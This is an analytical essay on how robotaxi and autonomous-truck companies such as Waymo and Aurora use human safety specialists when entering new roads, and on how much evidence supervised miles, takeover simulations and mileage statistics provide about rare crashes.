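Waymo was still testing Austin's freeways with specialists in late April, a month after Aurora had approved a route through the same area. Aurora's trucks had been driving on Texas highways for a year, and the company argues that interstate highways are alike enough for its system to learn new ones quickly. But Aurora's approval was a smaller step than Waymo's would be, because its approved trucks still carried an observer, while Waymo's specialists leave the car when they are no longer needed. When Aurora's Laredo route passed its review, the person in the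 driver's seat presumably stayed there but was no longer responsible for supervision.

Two directions of the same highway can need separate approval. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that Aurora opened its second driverless route, about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, roughly six months after its launch. Aurora approved the return trip later, in the release it announced in February. A border patrol station between the two cities may explain the delay. Urmson said in July 2025 that the trucks could already handle the station by themselves but that Aurora still had to validate their performance there.

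Supervised testing also takes trucks away from paying work. Aurora had ten driverless trucks in December 2025 and reduced that number early in 2026, partly to free capacity for validating new routes. Waymo has thousands of cars and can set aside a few dozen without most riders noticing.

Aurora, too, treated complicated road works as a separate problem. On 6 May 2026, it told shareholders that its next software release would include validation of "the full spectrum of complex construction scenarios" on its highway routes. Its trucks had already driven more than 370,000 miles that it called driverless, so the plan shows that another experienced operator did not regard ordinary highway miles as enough preparation for complicated road works. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Aurora's plan does not show that it handled road works better than Waymo, because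 Aurora did not explain how its trucks had been dealing with the scenarios it had yet to validate.

Some stops along an approved route still needed a supervisor. In July 2026, Aurora (2026) told analysts that it had recently begun supervised tests at weigh stations and of refuelling at truck stops. In the refuelling tests, truck stop staff fill the tank, and the system drives in and out. These stops are a little like Waymo's airports because the vehicle has to move slowly around people and follow local procedures after a long stretch of simpler driving.

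Another truck company, Kodiak AI, also introduced driverless hauling in stages. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that one customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, had ten fully driverless Kodiak trucks while Kodiak was still planning to launch driverless long-haul service in the second half of 2026.

### How a new truck removed the observer

Aurora eventually removed the observer by changing trucks. It bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering company Roush to fit them with backup systems and Aurora's new sensors and computers.

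Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora first tested the new trucks on a closed track. By May 2026, Aurora was also testing the new hardware on public roads and in the laboratory. It then completed a safety case for the new truck and hardware, and launched them on 22 July with nobody behind the wheel. That was about 14 months after PACCAR's request became public and a few weeks later than planned.

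According to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), Aurora's driverless trucks may carry a roadside assistance specialist on longer routes to help with problems such as a burst tyre. The specialist sits in the back and could not take over driving from there. Aurora's spokesperson said that these employees neither drive nor observe how the system performs.

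Aurora changed the truck, the sensors and computers, and the software in the same launch, much as Waymo did with the Ojai. Aurora could compare the new trucks with the PACCAR ones because both used some of the same routes. Its first work without an observer included hauling sand for the logistics company Detmar in West Texas, on a 60-mile route that Aurora had begun driving under supervision by February.

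PACCAR was still concerned after the launch. On 28 July, its chief executive, Preston Feight, emphasised that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). A day later, Urmson said that Aurora had 25 trucks in operation, only a handful of them the new Internationals. Most of the fleet therefore probably still had someone in the driver's seat. Aurora expected to have a couple of hundred trucks operating by the end of the year.

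Volvo has also influenced when its trucks start running with nobody on board. Urmson said in 2025 that Aurora would wait until Volvo was comfortable announcing a date. By July 2026, Volvo's self-driving unit planned to start driverless operation in the first quarter of 2027. Aurora had said Volvo first needed to validate its own vehicle software. A truck maker can therefore delay a driverless launch even when the driving system's developer considers the system ready.

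No comparable request from Jaguar, Zeekr or Hyundai appears in Waymo's published decisions, though a carmaker could have asked privately. PACCAR's request is a reason not to assume that the driving software has a problem whenever an operator brings a human back.

### Tesla's monitor and California's test drivers

Tesla put its safety monitor in the driver's seat for highway trips in Austin, which gave the employee better access to the wheel and pedals at higher speeds. This fits the view that freeways call for closer supervision, but Tesla was not putting a human back into an empty car, because its taxi service was not yet driverless and the employee was already on board. Insurance Journal described the arrangement in November 2025, and Tesla may have changed it since.

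Aurora has a different reason to use a driver in California, where it must start with a person at the wheel despite its record in Texas. In its second-quarter 2026 results, Aurora (2026) said it had applied to begin the "required drivered testing" in the state, which had recently opened its roads to driverless trucks.

| Case | Who wanted the human | What the human could do | How long it lasted |
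|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora's PACCAR trucks | PACCAR | Reach the controls, although Aurora did not expect them to drive | From May 2025; PACCAR was not ready to end it in July 2026 |
| Aurora's Dallas–Laredo route | Aurora | Supervise and take over | About six weeks |
| Volvo trucks with Aurora's system | Volvo and Aurora | Supervise and take over | Until early 2027, under the July 2026 plan |
| Aurora's planned tests in California | The state | Supervise and take over | Not yet begun in July 2026 |
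| Tesla's highway trips in Austin | Apparently Tesla | Take over from the driver's seat | Unclear |

Aurora could end the six-week period on the Laredo route when it was satisfied with its own test results. It could end the 14-month period with PACCAR's observer only by persuading PACCAR or finding another truck, so the length of that period is little evidence of how well the system drove.

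## What supervised miles can and cannot show

Aurora did not publish its supervised miles or takeovers on the Laredo route, and Waymo does not publish them for its new roads and vehicles. Even complete figures would be hard to interpret, because the specialist supervising a test drive changes what happens on it by making it safer.

The argument for bringing specialists back when the roads, the vehicle or the weather change has four premises:

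1. Evidence from the old conditions does not fully carry over to the new ones.
2. A specialist lowers the risk while the company gathers new evidence.
3. Supervised driving reveals what the car would have done alone.
4. Enough supervised driving can justify removing the specialist.

A company has good reason to put a specialist in the car if the old evidence is incomplete and a specialist lowers the risk. To treat the same driving as proof that the specialist can leave, the company also has to defend the last two premises, which are weaker.

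### How far old evidence carries over

Waymo answers the first premise by arguing that its system generalises. It told California that its technology is "highly transferable" to new places, and it opened Miami's highways to some riders about five months after its first driverless trip there. If what the system learned in Phoenix works everywhere, another round of supervision mostly adds cost and delays a service that may be safer than the drivers it replaces.

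The opposing concern is domain shift, the possibility that a system performs worse in conditions unlike those in its training and testing. Risk can also change because the car divides its time differently between driving situations. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a trip as moves between eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going fast and whether it has to brake for a hazard. In the model, serious accidents happen only above 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. A car on a flowing freeway is nearly always above that speed, so a good record on 25 mph streets is little evidence of how safe it is in the states where it could do most harm.

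Insurers face a similar problem when they have to price cover for robotaxis in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from a standard actuarial method that blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z = w/(w + K)

Here w is the number of miles driven in the city, and K is the average random variation within cities divided by the variation in true risk between them. The more cities differ in true risk, the smaller K is, and the more weight the estimate gives to the city's own record rather than the average.

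Jang applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million driverless miles, from June 2025 to April 2026. The average was 5.59 crashes per million miles, including crashes that were other drivers' fault.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Weight Z | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
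| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

These weights imply that K, the mileage at which a city's own record counts for half of the estimate, is about 56 million miles, which is more than even Phoenix had. After 500,000 miles, a city's record would count for less than 1% of the estimate.

Most of the estimate for a new city would come from old evidence. That seems to favour Waymo, but an estimate based almost entirely on old evidence can be very uncertain. For Miami, before any local data, Jang's fuller model gave a 95% range of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, about a 250-fold difference.

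Jang also predicted each city's crashes from those in the other three. A model that assumed one rate for every city did far worse than models that let cities differ, which supports the first premise. A refinement that borrowed more from cities with similar streets and pedestrian traffic did no better than simpler models. Jang's simulations suggest it would take about twelve cities to show whether the refinement helps.

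The city rates are rough because Jang had no mileage by city for those months. He divided the total among the cities according to each one's share of all miles through 2025, which probably gives Austin, the newest of the four, too few miles and makes its crash rate look too high. He also compared cities rather than types of road or vehicle. Freeways and side streets presumably differ more than Phoenix and Los Angeles do, which would lower K and give more weight to new evidence.

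Small doubts about whether evidence carries over can require a great deal of new driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, imagine a company that is 90% sure, before road tests, that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles in City A without a death, it can be 95% confident that the car's fatality rate there is no worse than a human's. The company then wants to make the same claim about City B:

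- If it is certain that the car is no more dangerous in City B, it needs no more miles.
- If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death.
- If it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because a perfect record in City A could mean either that the car is very safe or that City A is easy to drive in. Zhao and colleagues assume the worst that the company's stated beliefs allow, so they give as much weight as they can to the possibility that City A is easy.

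Waymo might reasonably be 99% sure that a new suburb much like those it already serves is no more dangerous than they are, but it could hardly be that sure about its first icy winter. Generalisation is therefore a good reason to shorten supervision for small changes, but it does little to justify skipping supervision for large ones.

### Whether the specialist is paying attention

Waymo's older data suggest that specialists prevent many minor collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019. It reports 46 real or simulated contacts with other vehicles or people. In 27 of these, the specialist took over and avoided a contact that simulations predicted would otherwise have happened. Most of the 19 real contacts were other drivers hitting the back of a Waymo car, which a specialist can do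 little to prevent.

None of those contacts, real or simulated, would have been likely to cause severe injuries, so the data provide little evidence of how well specialists prevent the worst crashes. Preventing those crashes is the main reason for having specialists.

The strongest objection to relying on specialists is that people are bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) used this weakness to induce fatigue, putting 20 people in a Ford driving simulator in the afternoon with nothing else to do. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected signs of fatigue in as little as 15 minutes.

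*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) describes fatigue and mental underload in drivers whose brain activity researchers recorded on a test track. At Level 3, the system drives but can ask the person to take over. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites research that found the same effect with simpler systems, where drivers who used driver assistance paid less attention to the road.

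The specialist's job gets duller as the software improves. If a system needs help once every 30,000 miles and a specialist covers 150 miles a shift, the specialist has to act about once in 200 shifts. A specialist who has just moved to a new type of road may be more alert, because the system's behavior there is less familiar and it probably makes more mistakes. That advantage fades as the system improves, just when the company is deciding whether to remove the specialist.

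Unlike volunteers in a simulator, Waymo's specialists watch the road as their job, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* mentions a programme to manage their fatigue. They can also be useful without catching every mistake. If they catch eight out of ten dangerous mistakes, they remove 80% of the risk from those mistakes.

How many mistakes human supervisors catch depends on the kind of mistake. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) argues that a safety case for road testing must consider how well human supervisors perform in practice, given the failures the company expects. Even a tired specialist may have several seconds to notice that the car is heading for a closed ramp, but may have less than a second if it swerves between cones to avoid a truck. The second premise is therefore sound for mistakes that develop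 slowly but doubtful for sudden ones at freeway speed.

### What the car would have done alone

When a specialist takes over, engineers can't see what the system would have done next, which is the evidence they most need. They can try to recover it with counterfactual simulation, which continues the drive as if nobody had intervened.

Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo simulated in 2020 what would have happened if the human driver had not taken over. Engineers gave the simulation the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings. They then ran the software version that had been driving and checked whether the simulated car's path crossed anyone else's recorded path.

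If the Waymo car's simulated path crossed another road user's recorded path, a crash would not necessarily have happened, because the other person might have reacted. Suppose the system slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the specialist sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing and speeds up again. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the car behind, still following its recorded path, appears to drive through it. A real driver would probably have braked. Engineers therefore replaced the other driver's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve, and checked again for contact.

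More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The outcomes of the rest depended partly on assumptions about how other people would behave. In one case, a car drove the wrong way towards the Waymo late at night. Waymo's engineers assumed that its driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react, so the simulation ended with the car hitting the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. If they had assumed an alert driver, there might have been no collision.

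Waymo's engineers called these simulations "informative, but not definitive". That is a fair description, because researchers can't observe what would have happened on a real drive under a different choice and can compare the outcomes only in simulation.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests two world models, which are AI systems that generate video of what a car's camera would see. In a typical case, a car pulled out of a side street, and the researchers asked each model to show the same scene as if the test car had accelerated. They had also run that version in a simulator, so they knew the other car would still have appeared.

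The models often left out the event. On a scale where 0 means the event is missing and 1 means the video matches the true outcome, they averaged between 0.24 and 0.38 over 186 cases. They were given only the moments before the event, so they produced a believable future instead of what happened on that drive. When Zhang and colleagues also supplied the recording of what happened next, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70.

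This result doesn't discredit Waymo's 2020 method, which started from the recorded movements of other road users and so would have kept the car in the side street. Zhang and colleagues did not test Waymo's newer world model. But their test covered only one second of driving, with other vehicles following a script. A company that uses generated video to judge takeovers has to show that its model preserves what really happened, and this gets harder when other drivers have more time to react.

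Work zones pose a simpler problem, because the published results count contacts and a car that enters an empty closed lane touches nothing. Unless engineers also check for closed lanes, a takeover in that situation would fall among the 99.9% that look harmless. Waymo says it also examines near misses and "other metrics", so it may have checked for closed lanes, but these entries would not appear in its contact figures.

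A plain count of takeovers is worse evidence than a simulation, because a cautious specialist takes over more often than a relaxed one even if the system drives equally well for both. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

Companies also need to record what kind of mistake occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes, and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that a log that counts failures without separating the two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use it cautiously. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the braking was necessary.

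The third premise is therefore only partly true. Supervised driving provides good evidence of how the system handles ordinary traffic, where specialists rarely take over, but much less evidence of how it handles dangerous moments, when they are most likely to do so.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a system makes a certain dangerous mistake once per million miles on average, and each mile carries the same independent risk. The chance of driving n miles without seeing the mistake is

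P = e^(−n/1,000,000)

If a driving system makes a particular mistake once per million miles on average, a company that tests it for 500,000 miles has a 61% chance, or e^(−0.5), of never seeing that mistake. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company would need to test for about 3 million miles.

By the same calculation, a company that drives n miles without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile.

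| Miles without a failure | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million-mile failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000, California's minimum for a permit amendment | 98% | One per 8,300 miles |
| 500,000 | 61% | One per 167,000 miles |
| 1 million | 37% | One per 333,000 miles |
| 3 million | 5% | One per million miles |
| 275 million | Practically zero | One per 92 million miles |

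The last row is roughly the rate of fatal crashes among American drivers in 2013. The research organisation RAND used this method to calculate that a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse than those drivers. At 1,000 miles per car per week, 100 supervised cars would take more than 50 years to drive that far.

Supervision increases the miles needed to find a mistake, because some mistakes go unrecorded. Suppose specialists take over before 80% of mistakes happen, and simulation correctly identifies half of the ones they prevented. Engineers would then learn about only 60% of the mistakes, and would need 5 million miles instead of 3 million for the same chance of finding one.

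After engineers change the software to fix a mistake, the earlier miles were driven by a different system, so the company has to decide again how much of that evidence still applies. Zhao and colleagues treat a new software version the same way as a new city.

### Why miles are the wrong unit

All of these figures assume that failures happen independently, but Waymo's freeway failures did not. The 16 known incursions in 2026 happened on only four days, with seven on one day in May.

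A test with no failures is much less reassuring if failures come in groups. Suppose they average one per million miles but come in groups of seven. A group then occurs on average once every 7 million miles, so the chance of seeing at least one in 3 million miles is 35%, compared with 95% if failures occurred independently. The company would need to drive about 21 million miles to raise that chance to 95%.

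Closures encountered would be a better unit than miles for this problem. A car may pass few road works in a million miles on open freeways at midday, but could pass dozens in a few thousand miles at night. If test cars pass 300 different closures without entering any, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the chance of entering each closure. That limit is still far too high for a large fleet, because cars that passed 100 closures a night could enter one every night on average.

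Engineers would also have to count different closures rather than the cars that pass them. Fifty cars running the same software past the same cones are closer to one test than to fifty, although the traffic around them varies. The company would also need a good mix of road conditions, because a closure on a wide, lit road may be much easier than one on a dark bend.

Counting by situation misses any situation that engineers don't think to count. Before April 2026, Waymo might have counted merges, debris and emergency stops and still overlooked gaps between cones. Miles include situations that nobody thought to list. A careful company would therefore report both miles and counts by situation, and show where the miles came from.

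### What else the company has to know

The best reply to these calculations is that a sensible company also relies on evidence from before the road tests, which can reduce the number of miles it needs. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a company that starts out 90% confident that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim for which RAND required 275 million. But if the company starts out only 10% confident, it needs 476 million, more than RAND's figure.

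Strong prior confidence needs a basis, such as a simple backup system that engineers can check thoroughly. If it comes mainly from enthusiasm about the software, the lower figure is meaningless. Popov and colleagues similarly call it impractical to prove safety through trial driving alone, because a company would need more miles than it can afford before deploying large numbers of cars.

The fourth premise therefore fails if it means that supervised miles alone can prove readiness for rare, severe crashes. It is more reasonable if "enough" includes good tests of important hazards and a well-supported argument about everything else. In that case, supervised driving is most useful for finding common mistakes and checking whether simulations match real roads.

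### Alternatives to a specialist

A company could try to get the same evidence without putting anyone back in the driver's seat.

Simulation can repeat one closure thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. But a company still needs real drives in the new conditions to check the simulation's accuracy, so simulation can shorten supervision more easily than replace it.

On closed courses, engineers can let a vehicle's mistake continue, with dummies in place of road workers. Cost limits these tests, and engineers can stage only the hazards they think of.

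Employee-only riding shows whether the car can complete a trip by itself, including the parts where a specialist would have intervened. But it does not protect people outside the car, so it is a poor substitute for a specialist until the company has good evidence about dangerous mistakes.

A small driverless fleet can gather the most direct evidence about safety while limiting the number of people at risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains why a step like this is unavoidable. Only large-scale use can remove the remaining uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposed solution called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the company uses its safe driving so far to justify a limited amount of further driving, then extends the limit as the record grows.

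Fleet size mainly affects how much harm can happen before the company reacts. If each car drives 1,000 miles a week, a fault that causes one failure per million miles would produce about one failure a year in 20 cars, compared with about four a week across Waymo's whole fleet. The 20 cars would take almost three years to drive 3 million miles, and the company should expect about three failures over that distance however many cars it uses. With specialists on board, most of those failures might end in a takeover instead of an incursion or a crash, which is the best reason to start with specialists in the cars.

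Runtime limits let the car restrict itself as conditions change. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents one such system for automated valet parking. The paper identifies conditions that make pedestrians harder to detect, including fog, rain, poor light and higher speed. The software combines live measurements of these conditions with evidence about the detector to produce a confidence score. A robotaxi could slow down, avoid freeways or stop when the score is low.

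Such limits work well for conditions the car can measure, and they are more precise than suspending a whole city's service in bad weather. They are less useful when the car misjudges a situation with high confidence. On a clear, dry night, a weather-based score could remain high while the car drove into a lane it had failed to recognise as closed. The slowdown in Waymo's June remedy addresses this problem more directly, but it also works only if the car detects signs of a construction zone.

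None of these makes a specialist unnecessary at the start on a new type of road. For smaller changes, such as adding a few blocks of familiar streets, simulation and a small driverless fleet may be enough, because the people most at risk would face a system with a long record in nearly the same conditions.

### Publicity and permits

A more cynical explanation, which is partly true, is that companies supervise in stages because it looks responsible or because someone requires it. Each stage gives Waymo something to announce, and both San Francisco's airport and PACCAR wanted a person in the driver's seat.

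Permit requirements don't explain Waymo's most important choices. After California's approval, Waymo waited about 20 months before offering freeway rides to the public, and it kept specialists in the Ojai after the state had stopped requiring them. Specialists cost money and delay revenue, so Waymo probably didn't keep them that long for publicity alone.

Supervised miles can be useful evidence even when a company drives them partly for reasons other than testing. A mile driven to satisfy an airport can reveal the same fault as one driven at an engineer's request. But publicity or a deadline can affect which miles the company drives and when it stops. A team that needs 25,000 miles for a permit can collect them quickly on easy roads, and a team with a launch date may mistake an uneventful month of testing for proof that the system is safe.

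Companies could reduce that suspicion by publishing their targets before testing starts. For freeways, these could include the number of different closures the cars must pass, the share of takeovers in which the system would have entered a closed lane, and the result that would delay removing the specialist. Outsiders could then tell whether supervision ended because the system met the targets or because the company ran out of time.
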